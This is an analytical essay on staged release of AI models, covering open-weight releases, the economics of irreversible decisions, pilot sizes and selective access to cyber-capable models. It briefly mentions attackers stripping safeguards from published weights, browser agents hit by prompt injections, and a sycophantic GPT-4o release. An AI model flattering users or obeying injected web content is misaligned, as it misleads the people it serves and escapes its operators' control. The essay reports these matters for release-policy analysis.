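A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, can never withdraw access. After the Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July 2026, Forkast pointed out that anyone could copy the files, remove the safeguards and run the model on a computer that nobody else could monitor. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes the UK AI Security Institute's warning that open models' growing hacking skills create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

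Moonshot planned to release the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in two stages. Maier (2026) reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model was available from 24 October through Moonshot's own apps and developer interface, and that the company promised the weights by 4 November. Once a company publishes the weights, it can no longer monitor people who run their own copies or cut them off. An expansion ratio is of little use for such a step, because the company can't limit or even count the exposure that follows.

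A developer can still limit what a model can do before publishing it. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The company removed cybersecurity data from the model's training. In an internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81%, while a version without this precaution scored 90.5% (InternetUA, *Щоб не озброїти хакерів*, 2026). Removing the data offers more protection than training a model to refuse, because users can't recover a skill the model never learned just by removing its refusals. They could try to teach it the skill with further training, but that takes data and computing power.

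Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would raise the absolute limit of what AI can do in cyberattacks. By this standard, the size of a step is the difference in capability between the new model and the best one an attacker can already use, so it varies by attacker. K3.1 Pro's predecessor scored only 33% on the hacking test, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The step was therefore large for someone limited to Moonshot's open models, but it may have added nothing for someone who could already misuse a stronger closed model.

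The UK institute estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months. A developer could use that time to study how people misuse closed models of similar ability before publishing its own weights. This evidence would be imperfect, because people may behave differently when nobody can monitor them or cut off their access.

Permanent access also protects users. No company or government can take away a model that people have downloaded, so those who depend on it don't risk losing it as users of Fable and GPT-4o did.

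### What the ability to stop is worth

Economists have studied a similar problem in decisions about whether to build on wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, argued that irreversible development has an easily overlooked drawback, because it destroys the chance to act on what people learn later. Henry made a similar argument the same year. The OECD notes that the argument applies only when a decision is hard to reverse, its result is uncertain, and there is an opportunity to learn more.

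In an invented example with two periods, a fully released system has an 80% chance of being benign and a 20% chance of being harmful. It brings a benefit of 3 in each period if it is benign and a loss of 7 if it is harmful, so the expected net benefit is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 7 = 1.0 per period.

Suppose the company releases the system to everyone now and learns by the end of the first period whether it is harmful. If the company can withdraw access, it does so only if the system is harmful, so the second period is worth 0.8 × 3, or 2.4. Adding the first period's 1.0 gives a total of 3.4. If the company can't withdraw access, the second period is also worth 1.0, and the total is 2.0.

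The company could instead begin with a pilot for 10% of users, which is worth 0.1 in the first period. If the pilot reveals whether the system is benign, the company expands only if it is, and the total is 0.1 + 2.4 = 2.5. If the pilot reveals nothing, the company still expands because the average is positive, and the total is 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1.

| Choice now | Full release can be stopped after one period | Full release cannot be stopped |
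|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Pilot that reveals the truth | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Pilot that reveals nothing | 1.1 | 1.1 |

When the company can stop a full release, releasing to everyone is the best choice, because the pilot only delays the benefits. When it can't, the informative pilot is best. But if the pilot reveals nothing, immediate full release is better, even though nobody can undo it. The irreversibility of a release therefore justifies a small first step only if that step is likely to reveal the harm.

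*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) uses the term "quasi-option value" for the extra value of waiting when information will arrive. Suppose outside research will reveal the truth after one period whatever the company does. Waiting is then worth 2.4, compared with 1.0 if nothing would be learned, so the quasi-option value is 1.4. A company that ignored future learning would compare 1.0 for waiting with 2.0 for an irreversible release, and would release. Subtracting 1.4 from the value of the release corrects the error, because the remaining 0.6 is less than the 1.0 for waiting. Immediate release would still be right if the first period of release were worth more than 1.4 on average, since irreversibility is a drawback to weigh against the benefits.

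Fisher and Hanemann distinguish this case from one in which people can learn only by going ahead. An oil company may have to drill a few wells to find out whether a field contains oil, but biologists can study a forest's plants without anyone cutting it down. AI companies face both situations. They can test safeguards before release, but they need real users to learn how often people encounter hostile web pages. This need strengthens the case for some early release. Economic models of learning by adoption develop this point further.

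### How large the pilot should be

Arrow and Fisher's argument is simplest when the choice is all or nothing. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) shows that some of the conclusions change when people can choose any level in between. Fisher and Hanemann add that the best level depends on how quickly extra development stops producing new information.

In the example above, suppose nobody can withdraw access from anyone, including the pilot's users. Let s be the share of users in the pilot and q the chance that it exposes a harmful system. The expected value over both periods is

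s + 1 + 1.4q(1 − s)

The first term is the benefit of the pilot in the first period, and the 1 is the value of a full release in the second period. The last term is the expected loss the company avoids by not expanding a harmful system. The table assumes that every user has the same independent chance of exposing the harm and a 10% pilot has a 95% chance of exposing it.

| Share of users in the pilot | Chance of exposing a harmful system | Expected value |
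|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 1.37 |
| 5% | 78% | 2.08 |
| 10% | 95% | 2.30 |
| 15% | 99% | 2.33 |
| 30% | Nearly 100% | 2.28 |
| 100% | Too late to matter | 2.00 |

The best pilot includes about 15% of users, but any size from 10% to 30% does nearly as well. A pilot of less than about 4% is worse than releasing to everyone at once, because it delays most of the benefits and will probably miss the harm. If the harm were easier to detect, the best pilot would be smaller.

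### When the assumptions fail

The example assumes that a withdrawal ends the harm and that users lose only the benefits. The next table changes these assumptions for a 10% pilot that reveals the truth and that the company can always end.

| Situation | Release to everyone | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Company can withdraw access, but the first period's harm continues at the same rate | 2.0 | 2.36 |
| Company cannot withdraw access, but can repair half of all harm | 3.4 | 2.57 |
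| Company can withdraw access, but doing so costs dependent users 6 units after a full release and 0.6 after a pilot | 2.2 | 2.38 |

If stolen data keeps circulating after the company switches off a system, being able to switch it off may be worth nothing. If harm can be repaired well, a full release can be justified even when nobody can withdraw it. And if users would lose more than 5 units from a withdrawal, the pilot is better even though the company controls access. If they would lose more than 7 units, stopping the harmful system would do more damage than leaving it on for the second period, so the company would have no reason to switch it off.

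The example also assumes risk neutrality, which means that a loss of 7 counts as much as a gain of 7. If each unit of harm counts double, the value of a full release that the company can stop falls from 3.4 to 2.0, while the value of the informative pilot falls only from 2.5 to 2.36, so the pilot is better even with a perfect switch. For a possible catastrophe, an average may be the wrong basis for the decision.

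Two periods is also a very short horizon. Over ten periods, an irreversible full release is worth 10, while a one-period pilot that reveals the truth is worth 21.7, because one period of delay lets the company avoid nine periods of possible harm. With more periods, a company can also extend a small pilot until it has enough evidence.

Finally, the company must recognise the harm promptly. If a harmful system looks benign until the end of the second period, an immediate full release is worth 2.0 whether or not the company could have stopped it. The pilot is worth 1.1, because it ends before anyone notices the harm. A company that releases a browser agent without a way to detect successful prompt injections has this problem even if it can switch the agent off quickly.

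## The case for larger steps

Small, slow steps also have drawbacks. People who want faster releases argue that using a system reveals its harms sooner, that delay withholds its benefits, that rivals will not wait, and that early access gives a few organisations an unfair advantage. All four can be reasons to release a system faster, but that does not always require a larger expansion ratio.

### Harms that only use can reveal

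Some harms come to light only when people use a system, so delaying the release also delays their discovery. If the company can reverse the release, it can act on what it finds. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) models this argument over two periods. A planner acting for society chooses what share of people will use AI in the first period. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in time for the second period equals that share, so a release to 10% of people has a 10% chance of exposing the harm.

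Let b be the benefit per person in each period, d the damage per person if the system is harmful, μ the chance that it is harmful, and δ the weight given to the second period. If the planner releases the system to everyone and can withdraw it, the expected value per person is

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

The first two terms are the average result of the first period. The last is the benefit in the second period, when people keep the system only if it is benign.

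In the earlier example about withdrawing a release, a benign system brought 3 units per period and a harmful one cost 7, so b is 3 and d is 10. If both periods count equally, a full release is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is below 46%. Without any learning, the limit would be 30%. At 40%, the planner expects to lose 1 unit in the first period and gain 1.8 in the second. (A 2024 manuscript of Gans's paper has a minus sign where this calculation needs a plus, which would raise the limit to 86%.)

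When the planner can withdraw the system, Gans finds that the best first step is to release it either to everyone or to nobody. This result depends heavily on assuming that the chance of discovery rises in proportion to use. The table shows what happens at a 40% chance of harm if a small pilot is more informative than this assumption implies.

| First period | Chance of exposing a harmful system | Expected value |
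|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0 |
| 10% of people, on Gans's assumption | 10% | −0.1 |
| 10% of people, if harm is easy to detect | 95% | 1.56 |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.8 |

If the planner can't withdraw the system, learning from use can make the best first stage smaller or larger. An optimistic planner withholds the system from some people at first, because the first period may bring bad news. At a 20% chance of harm, the best first stage on Gans's assumption is 86% of people. It was about 15% in the earlier example, where a 10% pilot had a 95% chance of exposing the harm. A pessimistic planner may start sooner than without learning. At a one in three chance of harm, a release loses money on average, yet the best first stage in the model is still 43% of people.

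Proportional discovery poorly describes faults that any user might report, because a company with a billion users can find most of them in a 1% stage. Proportional discovery is more plausible for effects on whole institutions. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of the paper, mentions misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers. Even then, someone has to measure the harm, and OpenAI was not doing so when it released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

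Gans does not always favour a large release. In a Project Syndicate commentary, Gans (2024) recommended running more small-scale experiments to find harms while people can still limit the damage, and finding ways to make adoption easier to reverse.

### Harms that time alone reveals

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, in which case some sectors that have adopted it can't switch back. The damage grows with the technology's abilities.

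The chance of a disaster, μ, falls for as long as none occurs:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Here λ is the rate at which a disaster would appear if one were coming. The equation does not contain the number of sectors using the technology, so society learns just as fast by waiting as by using it. The best plan is therefore to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add the others later.

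In the paper's numerical example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, a disaster would take 20 years on average to appear, and half of the sectors using the new technology would be unable to switch back. The old technology improves by 2% a year. The table shows the share of sectors that should have adopted the new technology, calculated from the paper's formula.

| Year | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
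|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

The path is convex, so adoption speeds up. In the slower-growing case, 26% of sectors adopt between years 20 and 30 and another 49% in the following decade, but the expansion ratio falls from about nine to less than three. So a plan can be "slow at first and then faster" while each step is a smaller multiple of the last.

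When a technology improves faster, the best pace for adopting it eventually becomes slower. A more capable technology can do more damage, and a short delay loses only a small part of the benefits when most of them lie far in the future. But if the damage would be smaller than the technology's benefits, faster improvement makes the best pace faster.

The long wait is largely due to the example's starting point. The new technology begins no better than the old one, so delaying adoption early on loses almost nothing. In the first column, no sector adopts it for about 18 years, yet the chance of a disaster falls from 20% to 9% in that time. That chance would still be 20% if learning required using the technology.

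### Why both models can be right

Acemoglu and Lensman's model suits weaknesses that testers can find before release, while Gans's suits risks that depend on ordinary use, such as hostile web pages. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use may help society learn, which could justify trying a technology in a few sectors first, but they add that it may also increase the risk.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, connect the two views by letting the chance of learning depend on the number of test users, m:

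chance of learning = (m/κ)^α

κ is the number of users that makes learning certain, and α, which is below 1, sets how quickly the first users provide information. If α is near zero, a handful of testers is enough. As α approaches 1 and κ approaches the whole population, the formula approaches Gans's assumption.

If a release would do net harm on average but the developer can reverse it, the best number of test users is

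m = κ(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α)), up to a maximum of κ

N is the total population, and Λ is the expected future gain per person from knowing more, divided by the expected loss per test user now. If N is one million, κ is 100,000, α is 0.5 and Λ is 0.1, the best test has 25,000 users. A developer that believes Λ is 0.2 will choose 100,000 users.

Doubling Λ thus makes the first stage four times as large, which is a good reason not to leave the estimate to the developer. Guerreiro and colleagues show that developers tend to test on more people than is best for society, because they ignore some of the harm to others and are more optimistic about the risk. The researchers propose that a regulator decide whether a test is necessary and, afterward, whether the developer may release the product widely.

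A newer argument from learning concerns AI that helps to build AI. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports Dario Amodei's proposal that a company wait before using a new model to develop the next one. But Patel wants the public to have the model for at least 90 days before the company uses it this way. Patel reasons that if a company can't trust its safeguards when the public uses a model, it can't trust that model to build its successor.

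Public use would help test those safeguards, but it would reveal less about how the model behaves when it designs other models, especially if the public version refused advanced AI research, as Patel suggests it could. The rule could also encourage a company to make its first public step early and large, because the 90 days would not start until then.

### What people lose while they wait

OpenAI complained in June 2026 that restricting GPT-5.6 kept the model from people who needed it. The company did not want such a process to become the long-term default, but it accepted the restriction as the surest way to a wider release within weeks. Its complaint is persuasive if the model prevents harm, the people waiting could use it immediately, and they have no good substitute.

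Suppose a security tool prevents one serious breach a month for every 1,000 organisations that use it. At first 200 organisations have it, and 100,000 need it.

| Schedule | Time until everyone has access | Breaches the tool would have prevented during the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Double every month | 9 months | 798 |
| Double every two weeks | 4.5 months | 399 |
| Multiply by five every month | 4 months | 369 |

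Small steps can clearly leave many breaches unprevented. Switching from monthly doubling to monthly fivefold steps would prevent about 430 more breaches, so the switch is worth making if the larger steps cause fewer than 430 extra breaches of the same severity. Doubling every two weeks would prevent nearly as many without making each step larger, but it leaves less time to notice slow harms.

Access to a tool does not by itself protect an organisation. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* explains that these models help defenders who can also decide which flaws matter most and fix them. IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* warns that many defenders, especially in critical infrastructure, lack the money or expertise to use AI. If only a fifth of the waiting organisations could act on what the tool found, the benefit of the fivefold steps would drop from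 430 avoided breaches to 86.

An article in Lawfare by researchers who coined "differential access", a policy of giving defenders an advantage over attackers, argues that defenders need staff, funding and help from institutions as well as early access to AI systems. For many open-source maintainers who already have a backlog of reported flaws, that support would help more than earlier access.

### A rival's clock

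In June 2026, Anthropic forecast that rivals would match Mythos within 6 to 12 months and warned that they might release their models without safeguards against misuse. If they do, attackers could have similar tools within that time, and a cautious release schedule that gives defenders access any later may protect very few of them.

With the same 200 organisations and 100,000 in need, suppose each one needs three months of access to find and fix its flaws, and a rival's model reaches attackers after 6, 9 or 12 months.

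| Rival's model arrives after | Organisations ready if access doubles monthly | Ratio needed for all to be ready, with monthly steps | Ratio needed with two-week steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1,600 | 7.9 | 2.8 |
| 9 months | 12,800 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 12 months | All | 2.0 | 1.4 |

Doubling every month is fast enough to meet the 12-month deadline, but it leaves more than 98% of organisations unprepared at the 6-month deadline. To meet the 6-month deadline, the company can either take nearly eightfold steps or halve the hold time and take 2.8-fold steps.

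A staged release could also start with the suppliers who write the software that all the others use. If there are 1,000 of these suppliers, monthly doubling can reach them all within three months. They could then have their patches ready by month six, although their customers would still have to install them.

The deadline is hard to estimate. On 26 June, 24 days after Anthropic's forecast, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of hacking ability. Sol had safeguards, so it was not the threat Anthropic had described, but the result shows how quickly a rival can catch up.

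The weakness of this argument is that every company can use it. If each one takes larger steps because it expects the others to, they all release sooner than any of them thinks wise. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of being first can cause premature releases, especially when companies' technologies are similar. It also finds that companies can wait too long because they hope to learn from a rival's experiment. A competitor's release date therefore doesn't always justify releasing sooner.

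The deadline set by a rival model's release is also not evidence that a company's own model is safe. Before that release, the deadline justifies faster access for defenders but not for everyone. Afterwards, if attackers can freely use an equally capable model, withholding the company's model prevents less misuse, so a larger step adds less risk.

### Who gets in first, and who chooses

Selective access can leave some organisations exposed to attacks that others have had help preparing for. S&P Global reported that JPMorgan Chase was the only bank in the first group to which Anthropic gave access to Mythos. In July 2026, the European Central Bank gave euro zone banks four months to draw up plans against AI-enabled attacks, although they had no access to the model (Canepa, in *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*). The ECB's Elderson said that lack of access did not excuse inaction,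 according to Startmag.

*Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), a Schneier on Security essay co-written by David Lie, objects that a private company was deciding alone which infrastructure to defend first. If the company overlooks a hospital or power grid, people who had no say will suffer the consequences. The essay also argues that 50 companies can't replace the expertise of the whole research community. Mythos may be worst at finding flaws in unusual software, such as the programs inside medical devices, but an attacker who knows that field could make up for that weakness.

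There is also a good case for selection. The same essay calls it sensible to start with the largest software suppliers, because they can fix flaws before attackers find them. One supplier's patch can protect millions of people who never get access to the model. Some of those left waiting also agreed with the limits. Deutsche Bank's chief executive, Christian Sewing, said in April that everyone was trying to get access but it was right to restrict it for now, techpartner.news reported in *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*.

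A larger step would not necessarily answer the critics. Specialists in medical devices would gain little if access grew from 50 large technology companies to 500, but they would benefit if ten of the first 50 places were reserved for neglected fields. The essay asks for independent audits, published performance figures and funded access for researchers, and does not insist on making the model widely available. An AI company could also choose at random among equally qualified applicants, which would be fairer and would make the early users more typical of later ones.

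Letting a government make the choice does not resolve the problem. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that, according to two people who spoke to CNBC, the administration had begun to decide which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the administration did not approve private companies' releases. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the government's rules for reviewing models were still secret, that the large companies had read them, and that open-source developers had mostly been left out. A coalition from left and right wanted the rules published, which would address part of the complaint but would not give more users access to the models.

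Limiting access to selected users becomes harder to defend the longer it lasts. Google's cyber defenders had Gemini 4 Argon for at most 13 days before everyone else, whereas euro zone banks were still waiting for Mythos three months after its launch. Patel worries that AI companies could keep their best models for themselves for even longer and gain power over everyone else. A firm date for wider access would limit such advantages, though a company should be able to postpone it if the evidence worsens.

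### When speed requires a larger ratio

These arguments are reasons to accept more risk. They can justify a larger harm budget, but they don't strengthen the record or make an incident in the next stage less likely. The table shows when each argument supports a larger ratio and when a different change would be enough.

| Argument | Supports a larger ratio if | Supports a shorter hold time if | Supports a different first group if |
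|---|---|---|---|
| Use reveals harm | The harm shows only when use is large, someone is measuring it, and the company can undo the release | The harm appears quickly and the current stage is large enough to reveal it | The current users are unlikely to encounter or cause the harm |
| Delay withholds benefits | Most people waiting can use the product at once, and they would gain more than the larger step puts at risk | Harms appear quickly, so a long stage adds little evidence | Only some of those waiting can act on what the product tells them |
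| A rival will not wait | Defenders can't get ready in time even with shorter stages, or attackers already have an equally capable model | More frequent steps would reach defenders before the deadline | A few suppliers can protect everyone else |
| Selection is unfair | Exclusion does serious harm, and the people left out are no riskier than those already admitted | The main complaint is how long the privilege lasts | The company has overlooked certain fields or countries |
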